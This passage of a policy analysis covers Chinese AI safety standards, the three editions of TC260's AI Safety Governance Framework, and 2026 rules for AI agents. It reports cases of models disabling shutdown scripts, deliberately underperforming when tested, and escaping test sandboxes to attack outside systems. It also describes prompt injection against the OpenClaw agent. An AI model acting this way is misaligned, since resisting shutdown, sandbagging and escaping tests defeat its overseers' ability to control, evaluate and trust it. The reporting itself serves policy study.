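The pass marks also apply to all the risks combined, with no separate mark for each. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the company needs only 50 on incitement to subvert state power. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of these. The model could give a forbidden answer to every one and still be allowed about 75 other errors. It could also pass the refusal test, whose bank needs only 20 questions on the same risk. About 12 of those would appear in a draw of 300, and the model may wrongly answer 15. The model could therefore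 meet both pass marks, although an official who noticed the failures would be unlikely to accept it.

Chance can also affect the result. Suppose the model would answer 30 of the 500 questions it should refuse, or 6 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit. The company only has to test 300 of the 500, and in about one in six random draws the model would make 15 errors or fewer and pass. Neither document limits how many times a company may draw a new sample.

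The company also writes its own questions. The documents specify which subjects the questions must cover but not how hard they must be, so a 90 per cent score at one company may mean something quite different from the same score at another.

### How many tests concern frontier risk?

None of the 31 risks is a frontier risk. The national standard's appendix sets out 22 assessments, and none of them examines whether a model can help with a biological or chemical weapon, deceive its makers or escape human control. In 20 of the 22, the assessor mostly reads records, inspects data or checks the user interface and technical safeguards. Only the assessments of the model's output and of its handling of intellectual property involve questioning the model.

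On a broad reading, a request for help with a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or fall under the catch-all category for content that other laws prohibit. A careful company could add such requests to its question bank, but neither document requires it to.

Even then, the scoring would be unsuitable, because it would count a usable recipe for a pathogen as one bad answer out of 1,000, the same as an insulting remark about someone's occupation. An error rate of up to 10 per cent may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, but a single answer that helps with weapons could do serious harm.

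A sentence in the general provisions of TC260-003 does tell companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It asks them to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But TC260-003 sets no test for these risks. The draft national standard that TC260 published in May 2024 omitted the sentence, as did the final version.

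TC260 has not explained the removal in any of these texts. The committee may have thought that a standard should contain only requirements an assessor can check, and it published a separate framework on AI risks that September. The deletion does not show that the drafters had stopped worrying. Removing the sentence had little practical effect, because a company could have ignored it and still got full marks on every numerical test.

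The national standard's additions concern the safety and cybersecurity of applications. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a phone or other device need a built-in module that checks their output against a keyword list and keeps a log. The module must update the list when the device goes online. This extends content control to models that work offline.

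Two companion standards came out on the same day and took effect on the same date. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers how companies collect, prepare and use training data. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the people who label that data, including their training and how companies assign their work. A regulator who wanted to know why a chatbot gave a forbidden answer could use the three standards to trace the problem to a data source or a labelling team.

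### The mandatory standard on labels

TC260 followed a similar path with labels for AI-generated content, but this time the standard was mandatory. It first issued a practice guide in 2023, which Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists among the supporting documents for the Interim Measures. The national standard, GB 45438-2025, was published on 28 February 2025 and took effect on 1 September, the same day as the labelling measures. It applies to companies whether or not they need to file anything.

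SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the labels that users notice "explicit" and those inside the file "implicit". Its appendices show examples of explicit labels and the settings in which companies should use them.

Labels are easier to make mandatory than most safety requirements. An inspector can look at a picture or open a file and see whether the label is there. No one has to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer, or on how many are acceptable. Still, the choice of subject partly reflects priorities, since the only standard in this group that is binding in its own right deals with deception and tracing content to its source.

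### What to do when something goes wrong

On 22 September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes three types of incident: content incidents involving harmful or illegal material, data incidents such as leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops working.

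A company rates an incident on one of four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the company's loss of business and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level below.

The guide then advises companies to prepare plans and teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. After an incident, they should contain the damage (if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model), report significant cases to regulators, and review what happened. A practice guide has no legal force of its own, so any penalty for failing to report would have to come from another rule.

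The guide covers frontier risk only briefly, giving AI that shares hacking or data-theft techniques as an example of a content incident. It mentions no other dangerous misuse and no loss of control. If a model copied itself to an outside server, its operator would struggle to decide which of the three incident types applied, since the cyberattack type is about attacks on AI systems.

Concordia AI nevertheless thinks the guide could be useful for more serious dangers, because companies could later use the same response teams and channels to regulators. That seems right for the channels, but containment is more doubtful, since suspending a service would not stop a copy of the model already running elsewhere. The guide is better evidence that officials were acting on Xi's request at the April 2025 study session for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

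### The standards that TC260 plans to write

The committee's plans address frontier risk more than its finished standards do. In January 2025 it published a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which lists 24 existing and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the list includes approved or unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The draft also proposes standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents and "guardrails", the safeguards that restrict what a system may do. One proposed guide to building guardrails is specifically meant to address loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

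The industry ministry is also developing AI standards, through a committee it set up in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee released a draft plan that includes standards on risk classification, the safety of agents, and methods for understanding how a model reaches its results. The committee aims to finish them in 2027 or 2028. These would be industry standards, which rank below national ones.

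On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety and chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Previously, a group for emerging technologies had handled the subject along with others such as quantum computing. WG9's four vice-chairs come from the national internet emergency centre, CAICT, the public security ministry's research institute and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

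AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at WG9's first meeting on 31 March. He also suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results. That would require tests that foreign governments consider relevant, and few of them would use a score on core socialist values.

Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
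- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like interactive services
- the safety of AI agents
- AI safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Two of these clearly follow other official decisions. The rules on AI companions came out six days after TC260 listed human-like services. The work on grading builds on the second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which sorts risks into five levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that in 2025 the committee was already inviting experts to help write the grading standard.

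No item on the list mentions catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The items on agents and guardrails are the most likely to cover them. The earlier map linked guardrails to loss of control, but "guardrail" can also mean a filter that blocks forbidden content. Whether a future guardrail standard covers these risks will depend on what it has companies test, whatever its title.

AI Safety in China says the new group shows that safety has become a higher priority within TC260, and that the group could speed up TC260's work. The group gives frontier risk an influential advocate in Zhou, whose laboratory studies the subject. But he has to work with vice-chairs whose institutions have other duties, including policing and cybersecurity. When the newsletter covered the group in spring 2026, TC260 had not updated its map to match the second edition of the framework. The newsletter says a new map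 would be the best early sign of WG9's intentions.

The number of standards is a poor measure of concern about frontier risk. Between February 2024 and September 2025, TC260 and its parent bodies produced detailed tests for chatbots' answers, rules for training data and data labelling, a format for labels and an emergency procedure. These show a growing effort to manage AI products. But over the same period, the one direct instruction about AI that deceives people or copies itself disappeared, and standards on loss of control remained at the planning stage.

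### Who checks the results?

Companies do much of the checking themselves. TC260-003 lets a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the legal representative and the people in charge of the assessment and of its legal part. One person may hold two of these roles if the report says so. The signatures give managers a reason to be careful, because officials know whom to contact if the report is false.

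A company that fails a requirement does not automatically fail the assessment. It has to explain the problem and, if its safeguards have fallen short, describe what it has done and how it plans to comply. The overall result is then "partially met". TC260-003 does not say whether the CAC will accept such a report, so officials have discretion, which they could use to help a promising company or delay one they distrust.

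Under the national standard, assessors mark each item as compliant or non-compliant but give no overall grade. The standard also calls for companies to repeat the assessment after important model updates, but doesn't define "important". A developer that changes its model every few weeks could treat most changes as minor. This is one reason for CSET's doubts about enforcement in a fast-moving industry.

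Neither document requires anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders can't see how many bad answers a chatbot gave, though they can calculate how many are allowed.

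## Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework compared

Since 2024 TC260 has also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that it revises every September. The framework covers AI safety as a whole, unlike TC260's standards, so its three editions show how the committee's account of the dangers changed as AI systems improved.

### Who wrote each edition

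The CAC guided the work on all three editions, and TC260 released each one during China's national cybersecurity week. The first came out on 9 September 2024. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023.

The national internet emergency centre organised the drafting of the second edition, released on 15 September 2025, according to a CAC statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the edition's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei as well as state institutes, laboratories and universities.

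The third edition followed on 14 September 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, and unnamed institutes and companies, but not the emergency centre. The leading drafters therefore seem to have changed, so some differences between the second and third editions may come from new authors rather than a new official view.

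No edition is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could still measure companies against the third edition, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The generative AI standard gained force in a similar way, but only because companies need the CAC's acceptance before a launch. The framework is not tied to any such approval.

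| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and for robots |
| Loss of control | A possibility for future AI | A possible result of a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle against it | Reported cases of deception and refusal to shut down; AI that improves itself |
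| Weapons and attacks | Misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge | Cyberattacks that agents start by themselves; a call for principles on catastrophic risk |
| Open-source models | Little discussion | Defects that spread; criminals training "malicious models" | Removable safeguards; no way to repair every copy |
| Social effects | A vague reference to employment | Falling demand for labour; emotional dependence | Effects on social structure; emotional dependence on robots |
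| Grading of risk | The idea only | Five grades | Same three grading factors |
| Main countermeasures | Few aimed at frontier risk | Filtered training data, emergency stops, human final say | Agent identities, limited permissions, human approval, sandboxes |

### Classes of risk, jobs and emotional dependence

The first edition sorted risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks came from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems, while "application" risks concerned cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics, according to issue 17 of AI Safety in China. The second edition added "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the environment. The third keeps all three classes, though its official English text calls the last one "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

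Geopolitechs describes the first edition as already having a derivative class, which conflicts with the accounts from SESEC and AI Safety in China. The mistake, if it is one, is understandable, because the first edition already included some of the content later placed in that class, such as changing views on "employment, fertility, and education" as a challenge to the social order.

The second edition was much more direct about jobs. It stated that the value of labour was falling as capital, technology and data gained importance, and that demand for traditional labour would decline markedly. The first edition's sentence about employment, fertility and education was kept next to this new one. The second edition also warned that disorderly construction of data centres was using up electricity, land and water (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

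The 2025 edition also warns that products built on human-like interaction could make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) extends this concern to machines with bodies, such as robots that provide companionship or help with nursing. The risks it adds include people mistaking the machine for a person, emotional manipulation, and unclear responsibility after an accident.

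Content security is a concern in every edition. Sheehan and Singer call the Party's focus on it in the second edition "unwavering". Even in the technical part of the third edition, the drafters repeatedly name "illegal information" (违法信息) as the harm that a fault can lead to. For example, a model might produce such information because an attacker got past its safeguards or because its training data was bad.

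### Loss of control

All three editions cover the risk of AI escaping human control, but they differ on how near that risk is. The 2024 edition says nobody can rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, "creating a risk of competing with humans for control" (The Straits Times' translation).

In 2025 the drafters kept the scenario and added a cause. AI might go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", in Jiang's translation, and end up "vying with humanity for control". They also added a governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, or "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Under this principle, people should be able to rely on AI in ordinary use and still be able to overrule or stop it. An appendix on trustworthy AI made this more practical. It called for human control at critical stages of a system so that people keep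 the final decision.

Two commentaries on the CAC's website explained the new principle in stronger terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap", because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping AI under human control. The contest for control was already in the 2024 text, so Hong overstated the change when he also credited the second edition with bringing existential risks into policy considerations. Publication on the official website gives both commentaries some weight, but neither is part of the framework.

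The third edition treats loss of control as a less distant prospect than the earlier editions did. Its preface states that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. It raises the possibility that the technology's speed and direction might 超出人类的预判和掌控, "exceed human foresight and control", and calls for vigilance. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, used almost the same words at a conference three months later. Within 14 months of his remarks, an official document contained much the same warning, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters took the idea from him.

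The text then lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks of models. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down and carried on with its task
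- a model that noticed it was being tested and deliberately performed worse
- a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score

The box names no companies, but its last example closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The examples come from reports rather than the drafters' own experiments, so they are evidence of what TC260 takes seriously, not of what Chinese testers have found.

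This passage is the clearest official Chinese description of misaligned behaviour in this account so far. It also bears on what Xi meant by "inherent" risks in Shanghai. Two months after his speech, drafters who claimed to be seeking answers to his four questions classed deception and refusal to shut down as inherent risks. They may have gone further than he intended, and these behaviours make up only one of the 17 inherent risks they list. Most of the others are familiar faults, such as invented facts, biased algorithms, leaked data and insecure software.

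The cybersecurity section also shifts its focus from human attackers to AI systems themselves. It still covers people who use AI to attack more cheaply, but adds agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal. The framework says that, in serious cases, this could cause a large incident without warning. Chen Yixin's article on six AI risks, published only a day earlier, described only human attackers. Two parts of the Chinese state thus described the dangers of AI quite differently, so neither text can be taken as the view of the whole government.

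### Weapons knowledge and open models

The first edition listed misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The second edition explained in more detail that AI models learn from broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. It said extremists could draw on both the knowledge and the documents to design, make and use such weapons.

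The English text calls this "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", meaning that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people. The same edition also uses "loss of control" for machines that escape human oversight, so a count of the term would mix two dangers even within one document.

The countermeasure proposed in 2025 was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. This could make a model less knowledgeable, but it would do little to stop a system from finding the material elsewhere when a user asks for it. The third edition's statement of principles calls for research on agreed principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, this edition includes all the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss, although the Chinese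 list is much broader.

Safety and industrial policy conflict over open-source models, because Chinese companies publish many of them. Sheehan and Singer call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. It warned that flaws in a base model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". But the countermeasure amounted to saying that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

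The third edition identifies the main technical problem with open models more precisely. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall, update or repair every copy. The same paragraph also criticises closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have little chance to check them. This comparison gives Chinese companies an argument for open models.

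### Grades and countermeasures

The first edition only raised the idea of grading AI systems. The second set out five grades of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor considers where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The third edition keeps these three factors and has a three-page appendix on grading.

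Most of China's binding rules start to apply when a service reaches the public or gains influence over opinion. Grading could correct this weakness, because "level of intelligence" would allow regulators to consider what a model can do. But a very capable model used only in its developer's laboratory would score high on intelligence and low on scale, and its grade would depend on how the assessor combined the two. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and expect regulators in each sector to fill in the details.

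The countermeasures have changed more than the list of dangers. AI Safety in China found that few of the technical measures in the 2024 edition addressed frontier risks, though the framework did call for research into how models reach their results and for sharing information about incidents. The 2025 edition proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also replaced separate advice for developers, service providers and users with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in these guidelines, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

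The third edition's largest addition is a nine-page appendix on managing AI agents. OhmyNews reports that, under the appendix, operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk actions. When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. These steps would address a common cause of problems, which is agents having more access than their tasks require. They are less certain to stop an agent that finds a way around its permissions, a behaviour the same document describes.

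Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to find polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. The second edition had already called for an AI safety assessment system, so by Wang's account important parts of it were still missing a year later.

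### What the third edition softened

The official notice describes the third edition as an update and names no risks that TC260 removed. Changes of emphasis are easier to identify than removals.

The principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control keeps its title but now begins with "agents' behaviour getting out of control" (智能体行为失控) and with international cooperation. Human survival, which Hong had put at the centre of the 2025 principle, now appears under the first principle, in a list of things to protect that also includes the public's rights and national security. The new wording is less dramatic about the future and deals more concretely with machines that exist today.

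The third edition also gives companies more leeway in one respect. Its first principle provides for trial and error in regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments that the AI companion rules also encourage. OhmyNews reports that the new text sets entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants would be exempt from liability. These exemptions could help regulators learn about a new product early, because a company that fears punishment has reason to hide its failures. The exemptions could also protect a careless developer if the conditions are loose.

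The length of each section is another clue to TC260's priorities. In the Chinese text, derivative risks, which include AI escaping human control, take up about two pages, and the technical countermeasures for them take up about one. The appendix on agents is several times as long. This shows that TC260 has most to say about systems that companies are already selling. It does not mean that TC260 cares less about loss of control, because part of that subject has moved into the appendix and the list of inherent risks.

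### Does the framework predict later rules?

Sheehan and Singer argued in October 2025 that the second edition could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They compared it to the voluntary AI risk framework from America's standards institute, but expected China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. They cited TC260's map of future standards, which came four months after the first edition, and the standards on labelling AI content. Ten days after releasing the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

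The labelling example is weaker than it looks, because regulators were working on labels before the framework existed. TC260 had issued a practice guide on the subject in 2023, and the CAC published a draft plan for labels on 14 September 2024, only five days after the first edition. A fairer test is to see what happened to the main items of the second edition after it was published.

| Item in the 2025 edition | What followed by late 2026 | Binding on developers? |
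|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on human-like products | Measures on AI companions, April 2026 | Yes |
| Ethics reviews | Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes |
| Human control and final decisions | Guidelines on agents, May 2026; work on a mandatory standard | Not yet |
| Five risk grades | Grading among TC260's priorities for 2026 | No |
| Misuse of open models | Proposed export licences, automatic for open releases | No safety test |
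| Nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge | No duty to filter training data or test for this knowledge | No |
| Falling demand for labour | No duty in the main AI measures | No |

The AI companion rules are the strongest evidence for Sheehan and Singer's reading. The CAC published a draft three months after the framework's second edition and the final measures four months after that. But the framework may not have caused the rules, since reports of harm to users could have influenced both. Ethics review predates the framework, as official norms on AI ethics date from 2021.

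The link between the texts is closer on agents. The 2025 appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision, and the May 2026 guidelines give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that by September China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. OhmyNews mentions a new national document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, though the GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance, not a requirement.

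On weapons knowledge, TC260 suggested removing sensitive material from training data, but more than a year later neither the main binding measures nor the generative AI standard required it. The record so far suggests that an item becomes a rule quickly when it concerns a product with many users and visible complaints, while an item about a catastrophe that has not happened can stay in the framework from one edition to the next without becoming a rule.

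A list of nearly thirty risks will match some later rules by chance, so a few matches are weak evidence that the framework predicts regulation. The framework is also a poor guide to what other ministries will do. For example, the third edition lists other countries' export controls as a threat to the AI supply chain, but a month later China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export controls on AI technology.

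Sheehan and Singer based their argument partly on the framework's audience, which they thought was mainly domestic because TC260 released it during cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. In 2026 the government also used the framework in diplomacy. A Foreign Ministry spokesman cited the third edition the day after its release, when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework may still have a domestic purpose, since the agent appendix would be of little use to a diplomat.

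### A substitute for law?

In September 2025, Geopolitechs argued that the CAC had issued its generative AI rules and was in no hurry to add more binding law. In its view, updating the framework annually through TC260 let the regulator keep its influence without committing itself. The framework would then take the place of binding rules, at least for a time, whereas Sheehan and Singer expected it to lead to them.

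This explanation proved partly wrong the following year, when the CAC and its partners issued binding measures on AI companions and other agencies issued binding measures on ethics review. The explanation holds up better for a general AI law, which China still lacks, and for catastrophic misuse, where the non-binding framework remains the main official text. A non-binding document has advantages, since TC260 can revise it every year and use it to describe a danger before anyone knows how to test for it. But a company could ignore all three editions' warnings about weapons knowledge without breaking any rule.

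## AI agents in 2026: from public warnings to a draft mandatory standard

At the start of 2026 China had no policy written specifically for AI agents, but by the end of June the state had ordered a mandatory standard for them. Almost every step in between has a date, so readers can check whether officials were reacting to events or following their leaders.

### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is open-source agent software, one of the tools Chinese users nicknamed "lobsters". A user gives it a goal and access to a computer, and it carries out the task by opening files, sending messages and running other programs. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions, according to AI Safety in China.

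In mid-March CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre, warned of four problems with OpenClaw. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, a technique called prompt injection. The agent can misunderstand what its user wants. Some plugins are malicious, and attackers can exploit known flaws in the software. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could also help spread misinformation.

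These warnings reached far more people than a technical notice normally does. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed one million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. One person can account for several views or forwards, but these totals show that ordinary users, not only engineers, had heard that agents could be dangerous.

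Officials soon moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covered OpenClaw from installation to removal, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud platforms where people run it. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, cited OpenClaw in arguing that a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator" and not just a showy tool that can do everything.

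Some of the work on agents began before the warnings. Thirteen Chinese companies signed safety commitments for agents in early February. Standards bodies were already drafting a national standard on security frameworks for agents and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. AI Safety in China expected OpenClaw to speed up this work considerably.

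### TC260's 90-page report

TC260 published a 90-page study of agent safety in the spring, before the government's May policy. The researchers divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and looked for ways each could fail, according to AI Safety in China. They identified 11 threats and proposed countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are problems that companies already face, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and errors that spread between systems.

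A few of the countermeasures TC260 recommends go further, such as limiting what an agent may do and how independently it may act, and giving people ways to intervene. The newsletter describes these as a sign of "some concern about loss of human control". That is fair, although a company would want the same controls for an agent that was merely unreliable.

The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. The proposals include standards on testing, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together, and grading agent applications by risk. A basic security framework was first on the priority list and, according to the newsletter, the most likely to appear soon.

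### What the May policy can and cannot require

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and high-level permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控, "behavioural loss of control". A Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the policy's term as "operational loss of control".

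News reports differ on the document's legal force. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* calls it a set of regulations with mandates and strict bans, and Reuters uses the words "rules" and "require" to describe developers' obligations. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) call it guidelines. A Chinese legal analysis on Mondaq describes it most accurately, as a "policy document" (政策文件). "Opinions" (意见) tell officials what to work on. They rank below ministry measures and cannot create fines, although the government expects officials to act on them.

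According to City News Service, the policy calls for mandatory standards, compulsory filing with the government and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. Recalls would be a new tool for Chinese AI regulators, but they would do little about the copies of open-source software like OpenClaw that users already have.

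The policy also calls on developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They should guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

The policy was meant to promote adoption as well as security. The CAC official presented it as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" programme of August 2025, which aims for an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 for "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents, and similar applications". Some reports apply this figure to agents alone, which overstates the target's ambition because the category also includes smart devices.

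### The mandatory standard

On 27 June, seven weeks after the policy, the Standardization Administration of China ordered a mandatory standard on agents. It is the first of 29 standards assigned in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which also covers heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. The standard's official English title, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", translates *anquan* as "security".

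The CAC is in charge, and TC260 will organise the work. The lead drafters are China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator; the China Electronics Standardization Institute; and CNCERT, which had warned the public about OpenClaw three months earlier.

The drafters have 18 months, the longest period in the notice, so their deadline is late December 2027. Companies will probably have some time to adapt after that. If regulators allow six months, as they did for the labelling standard, the requirements will take effect in mid-2028. Until then, developers have no obligations under the order.

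A telecoms newspaper gave more detail in an article that Xinhua republished on 28 July. The standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. It will turn general "red lines" into requirements that inspectors can test, and provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. The newspaper lists four threats as reasons the standard is needed: leaked information, loss of control over permissions (权限失控), misuse of tools, and departure from intent (意图偏离). The article is partly an advertisement for China Mobile, whose technical abilities it praises at length.

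The article calls the standard the first of its kind in the world, and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters the same. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes a shift from regulating content and training data to regulating systems that can act by themselves. That seems right about the subject, but how demanding the standard will be depends on tests that nobody has published. In July, China Mobile engineers Han, Chen and colleagues proposed 55 measurements in four groups to an international internet standards body in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (2026). The measurements combine inspection, tests of running agents and simulated attacks. The drafters of the Chinese standard may use some of these methods, but the proposal is not part of it.

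A second mandatory standard may follow. On 26 June the market regulator announced seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find each other and exchange information. The financial news site etnet reports that the regulator plans to eventually make the part on identity codes mandatory. For now the whole series, GB/Z 185-2026, is guidance. By 21 July the organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in major industries, according to etnet, which compares the codes to digital identity cards. A code could help investigators trace harm to a particular agent and its operator, if it is still attached to the agent.

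In the meantime, TC260 has worked on voluntary guides. On 1 July it released one for people and organisations that install, run and retire agents, according to a notice from USITO, an American technology trade association (*TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). On 29 July it opened a two-week consultation on a second guide, about security when agents interact (dates from Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

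### From the Shanghai initiative to Wang Lihong's warning

In July the CAC released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where agents were the theme of the year. The initiative is a non-binding proposal to other governments. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees its section on "respecting diverse governance models" as part of an appeal to developing countries. A promise that each country may govern agents in its own way will attract governments that dislike foreign rules, but it does little to establish common limits on what agents may do.

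Samm Sacks found the smaller sessions at the conference more practical. Speakers discussed whether an agent could have legal status and liability, whether agents from different countries should be able to work together, and how to apply consent rules to software that constantly needs personal data. China also hopes to spread its own answers to such questions, and the agent standard is the only one of the 29 in the June notice that the administration ordered translated into English.

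On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments), circumvent safety limits and attack real systems outside, Reuters reports. Concordia AI headlined its 10 September newsletter "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which suggests that the CAC was also talking about biological dangers at the time. The third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with its appendix on agents, followed on 14 September.

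### Ordinary faults and loss of human control

Most of these measures deal with faults that have ordinary causes, such as an attacker, a bad plugin or careless settings. The legal analysis on Mondaq gives typical examples. In one, overly broad permissions let a customer service agent issue refunds when it should only look up orders. In another, an agent used by an administrator remembers a password, and an ordinary user gets it to create an unauthorised account. In the third, an AI travel agent approves the wrong fares because someone repeatedly fed it false prices.

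Narrower permissions would solve the refund problem. But if the agent then found an employee's password and used it to issue the refund anyway, because that was the quickest way to satisfy the customer, its operator would have lost control in the stronger sense. The operator would need a way to notice what the agent was doing and stop it.

| Measure | Ordinary faults | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
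| CNCERT's March warning | Hidden instructions, misread requests, bad plugins, software flaws | None of the four problems |
| TC260's report | Most of the 11 threats | Limits on autonomy; ways to intervene |
| May policy | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, poisoned data | Ability to detect, block and reverse an agent's actions; users' final say |
| Mandatory standard, as reported | Leaks, excess permissions, misuse of tools | Possibly "departure from intent" |
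| Wang Lihong's remarks | Not the main subject | Models that escape tests and attack outside systems |

The term 失控 (loss of control) is again ambiguous. It refers to permissions, meaning who may open which file, in the newspaper's account of the mandatory standard, but to the agent's behaviour in the CAC's explanation of the May policy, which is closer to what safety researchers mean. "Departure from intent" is just as ambiguous. It could describe an agent that pursues its own aims or one that books a flight for the wrong day. The second case is closer to the misread requests in CNCERT's warning.

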